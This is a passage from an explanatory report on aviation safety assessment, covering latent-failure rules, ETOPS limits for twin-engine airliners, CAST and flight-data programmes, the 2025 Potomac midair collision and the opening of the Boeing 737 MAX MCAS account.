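−ln(0.05) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to accumulate that much.

Engineers can answer that they do not need to observe the whole system for that long. A component failure rate of one in 100,000 hours takes only about 300,000 failure-free hours to confirm at the same confidence level, and the fault tree combines such rates into a figure for the whole system. But that figure is very low only if the failures are independent, which Butler and Finelli identify as the crucial assumption. The searches for shared causes make this assumption more credible but do not prove it. This weakness is also important to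 Downer's wider argument about aircraft reliability (discussed below).

Flight tests before certification might cover only about 1,000 flights, whereas a successful type may make hundreds of millions over its lifetime. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Each six months without a failure then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

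This is a realistic account of how experience can justify continued operation. But the first step relies on a judgement that the developers have probably left no dangerous faults, and passengers bear the risk if that judgement is wrong. The evidence also remains far short of one in a billion for a long time. According to the paper, the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. That many flights without a particular failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure happens less than once in about 21 million flights.

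Building confidence in this way also requires comparing the original assumptions with what happens in service. In the mid-2000s the City University thesis found that equipment suppliers had no reliable way to learn how their products were performing at airlines. It also criticised manufacturers for using outdated or incomplete reliability data, and regulators for not requiring a particular method of analysis. Vertical reports that nobody systematically checks whether the assumptions in a safety assessment stay valid over an aircraft's life, and argues for using operating data to do so.

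### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

In August 2024 the FAA revised section 25.1309 and related rules, mainly to deal with latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the FAA acknowledged that the earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure combined with one other failure could cause a catastrophe. It added that weak standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents.

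An invented example shows how such a design could meet the one-in-a-billion limit. Suppose a device fails once in 100 million hours, and its backup fails once in a million hours without any warning. Mechanics check the backup every 20,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has already failed is about 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 2%. The chance of losing both is then

0.00000001 × 0.02 = 0.0000000002 per flight hour

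or one in five billion, which is well within the limit. But by then about one aircraft in 50 would be flying with a dead backup, and a single further failure would destroy it. Averaging hides the danger to those aircraft, much as it hid the period of high risk in the nuclear generator example.

The new rule limits how long such a danger can last. Manufacturers must first eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, for example by adding a monitor that warns the crew. Where they cannot, the FAA's guidance generally calls for the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks to be no more than one in 1,000. In the example, mechanics would have to check the backup every 1,000 hours instead of every 20,000.

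If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also limit the risk that remains once one of them has happened. The chance of the whole combination must still stay below one in a billion. In an example from the FAA's guidance, if the chance of the hidden failure is one in 1,000, the second failure can occur no more than about once in a million flight hours. If the second failure occurs once in 100,000 hours, the chance of the hidden one must be no more than one in 10,000.

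Other changes make the requirements more consistent across systems. Engine installations now generally fall under the same safety criteria as other equipment. Manufacturers must consider how a system failure could affect the loads on the aircraft's structure. Inspections that an assessment relies on to catch dangerous hidden failures, previously only industry practice, become mandatory. The FAA also added a separate "hazardous" grade, which European regulators already had.

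The reform took a long time. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended more reliable backup for rudder controls in 1999. In 2006 the FAA asked an advisory group for consistent criteria on latent failures and other issues, and it received the group's recommendations in 2010. EASA put them into its rules in January 2020, more than four years before the FAA. The new US requirements apply to applications for certification, so airlines can continue to fly existing aircraft certified under the older ones.

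## Twin-engine airliners over oceans

Airlines can count how often engines stop in flight, although nobody can directly observe a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. In 1985 the FAA began using the engine counts to decide how far from an airport a two-engine airliner could fly. Until then, with few exceptions, a fixed rule had kept US two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport. Regulators call the programme ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

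### The 60-minute rule

US regulators adopted the rule in 1953 for airliners with fewer than four engines. They measured the 60 minutes at the aircraft's cruising speed with one engine stopped, and applied the limit over land as well as sea. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of ETOPS, traces the restriction to unreliable piston engines. In 1952 piston engines failed about once in 4,000 hours, and a double failure happened about once in 8 million flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would average one double failure every 16 years. Larger piston engines also failed more often than smaller ones, which was another reason to prefer four small engines to two big ones.

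Jet engines have fewer moving parts than piston engines, and they did not become less reliable as they grew more powerful. In 1958 the FAA required an overhaul at least every 1,000 hours, but by 1968 the interval was 8,000 hours. In the 1960s the agency exempted three-engine jets from the rule that kept them within 60 minutes of an airport. It kept the rule for twins, few of which could fly far enough for it to matter.

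In 1976 foreign airlines began flying the twin-engine Airbus A300 across the North Atlantic under a looser international guideline of 90 minutes. The following year the FAA allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean, where airports were numerous and the weather was usually mild.

### The dispute over longer flights

Boeing wanted airlines to fly its new twin-engine 767 across the Atlantic. A flight from St. Louis to Paris cost about $30,000 in a 767 with 190 passengers and $56,000 in a 747 with 370. The cost per passenger was slightly higher in the 767, but an airline could fill the smaller aircraft on a route with less traffic.

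Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA, told Boeing it would be "a cold day in hell" before he let twin-engine airliners fly long routes over water. If one engine failed, he worried less that the other would fail too than that it might not be able to power the electrical, hydraulic and de-icing systems by itself. Boeing proposed extra sources of electrical power and longer-lasting fire suppression in the cargo hold. These proposals reportedly softened his opposition before he left the agency in January 1984.

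A representative of British airline pilots argued that the change would amount to permitting single-engine passenger flights over water, when regulators did not allow them even over land. McDonnell Douglas called the change a "totally new risk" that economic gains could never justify. The company had no long-range twin to sell, so its commercial interest was the opposite of Boeing's.

Boeing's Richard Taylor replied that extra engines help only when engines fail for separate reasons. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 had run out of fuel because of a conversion error and glided to a disused air base. Taylor pointed out that an empty tank stops every engine. He was right, but for the same reason, evidence that engines are reliable does not show that an aircraft is safe from such errors.

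### What the FAA required

On 1 February 1985, a TWA 767 flew from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute exception. In June, the FAA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) set out how airlines could get approval for 120 minutes, or up to 15% more if they met stricter conditions. FAA specialists had to judge that both engines would fail from independent causes no more than once in 100 million hours. For independent design faults alone, the limit was once in a billion hours, the same as elsewhere in aircraft certification.

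The specialists used statistics to support engineering judgement. They examined every significant engine failure and checked that the manufacturer had a remedy. They normally wanted 250,000 engine-hours of experience from the world fleet, and each airline needed a year's experience with the same aircraft-engine combination.

The FAA extended the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. It allowed no more than about one engine shutdown per 20,000 engine-hours under the 120-minute limit and one per 50,000 under the 180-minute limit. An airline normally had to fly for a year under the 120-minute limit before moving to 180. FAA rules still contained both shutdown limits in September 2026.

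Airlines did not want to buy a long-range aircraft and wait two years to use its full range. For the Boeing 777, the FAA therefore created a way to gain approval without prior service, based on extensive testing and evidence that the design avoided faults found in earlier aircraft. In 2000 it allowed some North Pacific flights to go up to 207 minutes from an airport. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) then allowed flights beyond 180 minutes more widely. It also applied many of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines when they flew that far from an airport.

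Approval depends on continued monitoring. Manufacturers track the shutdown rate across the world fleet over the previous 12 months. If the rate rises above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturer how it is responding, and can order repairs or withdraw approval. Airlines must investigate each shutdown of their own engines. If the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem, it can shorten the airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its approval until the airline corrects the problem.

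The FAA does not revoke an airline's approval for a high engine-shutdown rate alone, because one shutdown has a large effect on a small fleet's rate. Ten twins that each fly ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown in that year gives them a rate of 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, whereas a fleet of 100 flying the same daily hours could have seven shutdowns and stay below 0.01.

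### The chance of losing both engines

Consider a seven-hour flight on which the nearest airport is always three hours away, with engines that just meet the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. The chance that either engine stops during the flight is

2 × 7 × 0.00002 = 0.00028

The chance that the other then stops during the diversion is

3 × 0.00002 = 0.00006

Multiplying these gives about 1.7 in 100 million per flight, or 2.4 in a billion per hour. The real risk is lower in that most of a flight is closer to an airport, but the remaining engine may be more likely to fail because it is working harder, which would raise the risk.

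The same calculation shows how the limits compare with the piston engines of 1952:

| Engines | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion time | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engines, 1952 | 0.25 | 1 hour | 125 |
| Jets at the 120-minute limit | 0.05 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Jets at the 180-minute limit | 0.02 | 3 hours | 2.4 |
| Jets with half that shutdown rate | 0.01 | 3 hours | 0.6 |

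The rate in the second row equals the FAA's target of one double failure in 100 million hours. Jets at the 180-minute limit are about 50 times less likely to suffer a double failure than the piston twins were, even though they are three times as many minutes from an airport. The shutdown rate enters the calculation twice, once for each engine, so halving it cuts the risk to a quarter, while halving the diversion time only halves the risk.

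The shutdown rate is much easier to measure than the rate of double failures, but 250,000 engine-hours still leave a lot of uncertainty. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the FAA would expect only five in that time. If it observed five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.0065 to 0.047. At the top of that range, the risk of losing both engines would be more than five times the estimate based on a rate of 0.02. Continued monitoring narrows this uncertainty as the fleet flies more.

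### One cause, several engines

As with the two diesel generators, shared causes can add more risk than independent failures even if they account for only a small share of shutdowns. Suppose that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. The aircraft has 0.00004 shutdowns per hour, so shared causes would stop both engines 40 times in a billion hours, about 17 times the figure for independent failures. Even if only one shutdown in 17,000 had such a cause, the total risk of losing both engines would be double the risk from independent failures alone.

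#### Eastern Air Lines, 1983

On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines flight from Miami to Nassau lost power in all three engines. Mechanics had fitted each engine with a magnetic plug that catches metal particles in the oil, but had left off the rubber seals, so oil leaked from all three engines.

The crew shut down one engine when its oil pressure fell, then turned back to Miami, where the weather was better. The other two engines stopped within about five minutes of each other. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 to 4,000 feet (4,000 to 1,200 metres), according to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident summary, *Eastern Airlines Inc. Lockheed L-1011, N334EA*. The crew then restarted the first engine and landed safely with all 172 people on board.

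The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) describes 12 earlier oil-loss incidents on the airline's engines of this type in under two years. Eight led to an engine shutdown, and in three of these the mechanics had left off the seals. After the first four incidents, the FAA had the airline rewrite the mechanics' instructions, but eight more incidents followed. The FAA's chief maintenance inspector for the airline knew about all 12 and treated each as one mechanic's mistake. A shutdown rate would have included the eight shutdowns but would not have shown that the same mistake could stop every engine on one aircraft.

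#### Air Transat, 2001

On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board ran out of fuel over the Atlantic after a fuel leak. GPIAA's *All Engines-out Landing Due to Fuel Exhaustion* (2004), the report by Portugal's accident investigators, traces the leak to an engine change. Mechanics had fitted a fuel tube and a hydraulic tube from different versions of the engine. The tubes touched, and the fuel tube broke.

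The crew noticed that the right tanks held less fuel than the left. Working from memory, they opened a valve that let the left tanks supply the right engine, where the leak was. The fuel in the left tanks fell from 7.75 to 3.65 tonnes in 13 minutes. The right engine stopped at 06:13 and the left at 06:26, about 65 nautical miles (120 kilometres) from an airport in the Azores. The captain glided the aircraft to a landing. Eighteen people were injured in the evacuation, but nobody died.

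The maintenance mistake affected only one engine, but the crew's response spread its effects to the other. GPIAA found that the pilots had never trained for a fuel leak. The industry had considered leaks rare and assumed that routine checks and common sense would reveal one quickly, so it rated the overall risk as low. This crew did not notice the problem until the aircraft had lost more than six tonnes of fuel.

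Canada's regulator suspended the airline's permission to fly its A330s on extended routes. It later restricted the airline's other twin-engine aircraft to within 90 minutes of an airport. It acted because of a single incident, without waiting for the engine shutdown rate to rise.

### Precautions against shared causes

ETOPS rules deal with shared causes mainly through requirements on design and maintenance. Airlines must control "dual maintenance", in which mechanics do the same work on both engines during one visit, because a repeated mistake could disable both. They must also verify repairs to important systems, monitor the engines' oil use and carry out a special check before departure. These measures are aimed at mistakes like Eastern's. ETOPS also requires airlines to control which parts they install, but GPIAA found that no regulation required anyone to compare the exact versions of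 two engines before replacing one with the other.

Aircraft need at least three independent electrical generators. The cargo hold's fire suppression must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes. Airlines must also carry enough fuel to reach an airport after losing an engine and cabin pressure at the worst point of the route. They plan for this combination regardless of how likely it is, much as nuclear designers plan for an assumed pipe break.

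In 1987 a report that the FAA had commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised parts of this system. According to DeSantis, it objected that the FAA measured diversion times in still air. A headwind could lengthen a diversion by 20% or more, so a 120-minute diversion could take 144 minutes, longer than the fire suppression would last. The report also found no clear statement of how the FAA assessed the risk, and said that the international risk models lacked "rigor or detail". The FAA initially resisted releasing the report and released it only in April 1988.

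After the Air Transat flight, GPIAA recommended a compulsory warning of fuel loss. The A330's computer could already give one, but regulators had not required airlines to activate it. The FAA's 2007 rule requires a low-fuel alert on new ETOPS designs, though it exempts existing twin-engine types approved for up to 180 minutes.

### The record since 1985

From May 1985 to December 1986, 767s made about 13,000 ETOPS flights and had 25 reported incidents, 21 of which led the crew to turn back or divert. Only six of the 25 happened more than an hour from an airport. An FAA official admitted being "a little surprised at the frequency of engine problems" in the first six months.

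Engines then became more reliable. The FAA wrote in 2007 that before ETOPS it had thought 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours was the best possible rate, and that rates had since fallen to 0.01 or lower. Defense Daily calculated that, at a rate of 0.01, an engine would stop about once in 6,200 eight-hour flights, or roughly once a week when airlines were making 1,000 ETOPS flights a day. A shutdown can still mean a long flight on one engine, as in 2003, when a United Airlines 777 flew for 177 minutes on its remaining engine before landing in Hawaii.

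Airlines had made more than 5.5 million ETOPS flights by about 2007, according to Boeing's *Significant Changes* (2015). DeSantis concluded in 2013 that no ETOPS flight had been lost to a danger the programme was meant to address. That conclusion depends partly on excluding a British Airways 777 that crashed just short of a London runway in 2008. DeSantis excludes it because it was landing at the time, but a single cause still made both engines fail, since ice in the fuel system had restricted the flow to both.

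The record of 5.5 million flights is consistent with the calculated rate of 1.7 independent double failures per 100 million flights, but is too short to confirm it. At that rate, about 0.09 such failures would be expected. None occurred, which shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below one in 1.8 million flights, a limit about 30 times the calculated rate. The Air Transat flight did lose both engines over the ocean, but the two failures were not independent. One such event in 5.5 million flights is about 11 times the rate calculated for independent failures, which is some evidence that shared causes are the larger danger.

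### Safer flying or cheaper flying?

In 1985 the FAA aimed to let twins fly farther while keeping them as safe as aircraft with three or four engines. The benefit was therefore mainly economic. On the first Boston to Paris flight, the 767 burned about 10,000 pounds (4,500 kilograms) of fuel an hour, 7,000 pounds less than the larger three-engine aircraft that usually flew the route.

If all engines are equally reliable, a twin is more likely than a three- or four-engine aircraft to lose all power through independent failures. But the calculated risk of 2.4 in a billion per hour was about one four-hundredth of the rate of severe accidents from all causes that British regulators had used for Concorde, so accepting it made little difference to a passenger's total risk.

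The conditions attached to the permission probably made flying safer. The FAA credits ETOPS design and maintenance requirements with much of the fall in engine shutdowns. United Airlines also applied ETOPS maintenance to its four-engine 747s, although the rules did not require it, and reported far fewer shutdowns. However, the FAA was judging its own programme, and airlines had other reasons to prevent shutdowns. Airline staff at a 1991 industry seminar put the average cost of a shutdown at $850,000, more than a typical aircraft's annual profit.

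Investigating shutdowns and fixing their causes made engines more reliable, and airlines could have done this without the model. The model, which multiplied two failure rates, contributed a minimum engine reliability for each diversion time. Manufacturers and airlines then had a commercial reason to meet that minimum, because it determined which routes an aircraft could fly.

ETOPS also led the FAA to correct a weakness in the rules for larger aircraft. Losing cabin pressure forces an aircraft down to an altitude where it burns more fuel. The rules required twins, but not four-engine aircraft, to carry enough fuel to reach an airport after such a loss. Boeing calculated that on a 16-hour route, a modern four-engine aircraft with normal reserves could not reach either its origin or its destination if it lost pressure between about 7.25 and 12.5 hours into the flight, and would run out of fuel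 unless there was a suitable airport on the way. The 2007 rule requires three- and four-engine passenger aircraft to carry enough fuel for such a diversion when they fly more than 90 minutes from an airport.

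## The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team and routine flight data

Under ETOPS, regulators tracked how often engines stopped, but most fatal airline accidents had other causes. Crews lost control of working aircraft or flew them into mountains. Certification analyses did little to prevent these accidents because they usually assume that pilots respond correctly. In 1997, US regulators and companies began to model the risks of flying airliners as well as the risks in their design.

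### An 80% cut in ten years

In February 1997 a White House commission proposed cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Two crashes the year before, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, had killed 340 people. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, adopted the goal. According to CAST, its members included Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations, pilots' unions and government agencies. The team could not make rules, but it developed safety measures that airlines adopted voluntarily.

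CAST's analysts began with reports on past accidents. They broke each accident into a sequence of events, such as a misread chart, an early descent and a late warning, and asked what could have interrupted the sequence at each step. Nuclear analysts, by contrast, draw event trees to find accidents that might happen.

Experts then rated each proposed measure on how well it would have worked in the accident, how confident they were that it would perform as intended, and how relevant it was to future accidents. CAST weighed these ratings against cost and feasibility, chose a set of measures and tracked their adoption.

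An example with invented numbers shows how such scores combine. Suppose the record contains three accidents, and experts estimate the chance that each of two measures would have prevented them:

| Past accident | Share of people on board killed | Chance that new approach procedures prevent it | Chance that extra crew training prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight into terrain | 100% | 60% | 50% |
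| Loss of control | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Runway overrun | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Weighting each accident by the share of people on board it killed gives a total risk of 2.2. The procedures alone would remove 0.6, or 27%, and the training alone would remove 0.8, or 36%. Together they would remove 50% rather than the combined 63%, because both could prevent the same flight into terrain. If only half the crews received the training, the combined reduction would be 39%, so CAST had to track adoption as well as choose good measures.

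CAST's measures against flying into terrain included terrain warning equipment, standard cockpit procedures, and approaches with one steady descent. These approaches were meant to replace those on which pilots descended in steps and could lose track of the next altitude. CAST's measures against loss of control included training pilots to recover from stalls and unusual attitudes, and designing new aircraft whose computers keep them within safe limits. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* lists 127 measures in all.

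This method directs money towards preventing the kinds of accidents that have killed people before. However, its scores are expert judgements, and it gives no weight to hazards that have not yet caused a recorded accident.

### The claimed 83% fall

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The figure also appears in CAST's nomination for the Collier Trophy, an aviation award that CAST won for 2008. According to NASA, the Air Transport Association, an airline lobby group, submitted the nomination. The association was a member of CAST.

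CAST's original goal concerned the rate of fatal accidents, but the 83% is a fall in fatality risk, so it does not show that CAST met that goal. Fatality risk usually means a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, so it also depends on the share of people on board who die in each accident. Suppose ten fatal accidents in one period each kill everyone on board, and five in the next, over the same number of flights, each kill a third. The accident rate has halved, but the fatality risk has fallen by 83%.

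The baseline for the 83% fall is also unclear. No passenger died in a crash on a scheduled US airline flight in 1998, so comparing deaths in 1998 and 2008 cannot produce the figure. It must use averages over several years or a modelled level of risk. SKYbrary dates the fall to 2007, while the FAA and NASA date it to 2008. The end date matters because fatal crashes were so rare by then. Both dates exclude the February 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, in which the crew of a Colgan Air turboprop lost control and 50 people died.

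SKYbrary credits the fall to CAST's measures alone. The FAA credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", as does NHTSA (2016), the US road safety agency, in its summary of lessons from aviation. The FAA's version is more believable. If fatality risk would have fallen by 5% a year without CAST, it would have dropped to 60% of its starting level in ten years. It reportedly fell to 17%, so CAST could have removed at most 72% of the risk that would otherwise have remained. If the risk would have fallen by 10% a year without CAST, CAST could have removed at most about half. Both rates are invented, and estimating CAST's actual effect would require knowing how quickly airliners would have become safer without it.

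### Flight recorders, voluntary reports and ASIAS

With fewer fatal accidents to study, CAST turned to data from ordinary flights. It also set a goal of halving fatality risk again between 2010 and 2025.

Airlines download data from flight recorders after routine flights and search them for warning signs, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report mistakes and hazards through voluntary programmes. Airlines and the FAA cannot use an accepted report to discipline the person who filed it unless the conduct was deliberate or grossly negligent.

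Since 2007 the FAA and the industry have pooled much of this information in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details and combines the data with radar tracks and other records. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS has recorder data from more than 32 million flights, and the number of participating organisations grew from 42 in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024.

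ASIAS looks for patterns and, unlike the NRC's precursor programme, does not evaluate individual events. Confidentiality encourages airlines to share their data but limits who can learn from it. The NTSB can request information only about specific US airline accidents and needs the ASIAS board's approval to publish it.

### Safety management systems

Organisations act on such data through their safety management systems, which FAA policy divides into four parts. Safety policy sets out who is responsible, and safety risk management means finding hazards and deciding what to do about them. Safety assurance checks whether the precautions work. Safety promotion covers training and a culture in which staff can report problems without fear.

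The FAA has required safety management systems at US airlines since 2018, five years after they became an international standard. In April 2024 the FAA (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter airlines, air tour companies and certain aircraft manufacturers, giving them one to three years to comply. The rule, *Safety Management Systems*, cites a congressional mandate and NTSB recommendations among its reasons.

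The rules require a process but not a particular kind of model. An organisation can meet them with a simple likelihood-and-severity grid, so the quality of its risk management depends heavily on which hazards its staff look for and whether managers act on the results.

### The collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 67 people on board died, making it the deadliest US aviation accident since 2001. The FAA's air traffic organisation and PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, both had safety management systems.

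The jet was about to land on runway 33, a secondary runway whose approach crosses the river. The helicopter was flying along the river on Route 4, a published path with a ceiling of 200 feet (61 metres) there. Its crew had told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, but the NTSB concluded that they did not know a collision was imminent. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

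The NTSB then collected records of earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport:

| Type of record | Period | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile (1.9 km) apart horizontally and 400 feet (120 m) vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet (460 m) apart horizontally and 200 feet (61 m) vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 2.2 |
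| Radar: no more than 500 feet (150 m) apart, with the helicopter on Route 1 or 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 5.6 |
| Traffic alerts in airliner cockpits caused by helicopters | 2021 to 2024 | 111 |
| Voluntary reports of close calls by airline pilots | February 2020 to October 2024 | 1.5 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |

The first row adds up to 15,214 encounters, but most of them were not near misses. Controllers routinely let helicopter crews pass airliners by sight, and the radar counts do not show which encounters these were. The encounters within 500 feet are more worrying.

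A rough calculation from the radar data suggests how dangerous the routes were. Aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other 65.6 times a month and within 500 feet 5.6 times, so halving the distance cut the number of encounters 11.7-fold. If the same pattern continued for three more halvings, to about 60 feet, the two aircraft would be close enough to touch

5.6 × 12 ÷ 11.7³ ≈ 0.042 times a year

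or once in 24 years. If each halving cut the number only eightfold, the answer would be once in about eight years. The pattern may not hold at such short distances, because crews who see each other turn away, and part of the data comes from the weeks around the crash. But analysts could have made a similar estimate from the earlier years, and even one collision in 24 years would have been a strong reason to move the route.

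Checking the route against a fixed separation rule could have revealed the same danger without any estimate of probability. A helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet (23 metres) below a jet on the standard descent to runway 33, and the gap would shrink if the helicopter flew farther out over the water. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on that part of the route also exceeded the altitude limit at some point.

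### Why the data did not lead to action

#### Averages that hid the danger

The FAA and ASIAS had compared collision risk at different airports, and Reagan National did not stand out. They combined all traffic at each airport and did not examine helicopters separately.

One of the measures also missed some encounters at low altitude. It counted instructions from the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which first alerts the crew to nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend. To prevent false alarms, the system does not give these instructions to a descending aircraft below about 900 feet (270 metres), and airliners crossed Route 4 below that height. Crews near Reagan National received 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The earlier traffic alerts work at lower altitudes, but about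 half of the airliners using the airport did not save them in the data that airlines monitored.

The FAA had better data. One of its radar systems could show how close aircraft came to each other, but the agency used it mainly to study efficiency and had not used it to track close encounters near airports. Another system flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed these mainly for compliance with rules and classified none as a near collision. In her statement to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) criticised these reviews as subjective and noted that pilots and controllers had made multiple reports of close calls over the same period.

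The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close". It had no thresholds like those behind the NRC's colour-coded findings, so no number of close encounters would have forced it to act.

#### Information that did not reach the right people

PSA had no access to the FAA's radar counts, and its own reviews had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they were setting off warnings in airliners, and one changed its procedures after it found out.

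The Army did not take part in ASIAS or collect flight data from its helicopters to monitor safety. Defence department policy required it to, but an Army official testified that the requirement was not funded. If Army safety staff had analysed such data, they would probably have noticed how often crews exceeded the altitude limit. There were no near-miss reports because pilots hardly used the reporting system.

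#### Warnings that managers rejected

Controllers at the airport had recognised the danger without a national analysis. They formed a working group after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013. The group proposed moving or removing the part of Route 4 beside the airport, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it.

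The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because, under its chart standards, hotspots referred to movements on the ground. FAA rules called for an annual review of helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence of documented reviews in the Washington area. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and one former specialist would not speak to them until her retirement was final.

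Better modelling might still have helped, because an estimate like the one above would have made the controllers' proposal harder to dismiss. But that proposal was already clear, and it came from the people who knew the airspace best. As with TEPCO's tsunami calculation, nobody had to act on the warning or explain why they had not. The FAA's safety management system therefore met only part of the definition of institutionalised risk modelling. Its policies required risk management and its staff collected a lot of data, but decisions about Route 4 did not depend on either.

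### The FAA's response

The FAA restricted flights around the airport immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urged it to close part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from it in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts, which the NTSB rated as exceeding its recommendation. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports that the FAA then issued an interim rule in January 2026.

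The FAA also began using its data differently. In April 2025 it published an analysis of helicopter routes at other US airports, based on radar tracks, cockpit warnings and reports of near collisions. The analysis identified further hazards and proposed changes. Because the FAA already had these types of data, this is some evidence that it could have found the problem at Reagan National earlier. In December 2025 the agency announced that a single safety management system would replace its divisions' separate ones. FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* lists a new Safety Integration Office among the changes.

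In January 2026 the NTSB issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In one, it called for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database showing where they happen. In another, it asked the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision while the data are still available. According to The Air Current, the FAA said it had fully addressed seven recommendations and planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027.

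In September 2026 the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations "unacceptable", according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). The main dispute concerned ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft and can warn the crew. In an NTSB simulation, it would have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, about 40 seconds earlier than the warning they received. The FAA had not agreed to require it. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July that the agency could proceed without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. By mid-September the House and the Senate had each passed a safety bill but had not agreed on a common text.

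## The Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor sent wrong readings to flight-control software, which then repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered before the aircraft entered service that this software might activate when it should not. It used the method of grading failures that grew out of the Concorde work, and concluded that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

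### What MCAS did and how it grew

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner dating from 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous version's, and Boeing found early in the design work that they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle becomes too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

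Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It acted on the reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

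Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, where it operated only at high speed. At first, the 737 MAX version did too, but flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016. After the crashes, the FAA asked experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review the certification. Their chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

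The certified version of MCAS tilted the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. In the two crashes, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, enough to move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still indicated a steep angle, MCAS activated again five seconds later.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than its right. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments on the two sides disagreed about airspeed and altitude. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each push until the last few, which they only partly reversed. All 189 people on board died.

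A different crew had experienced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The problem returned almost as soon as they reconnected it, so they disconnected it again and flew to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

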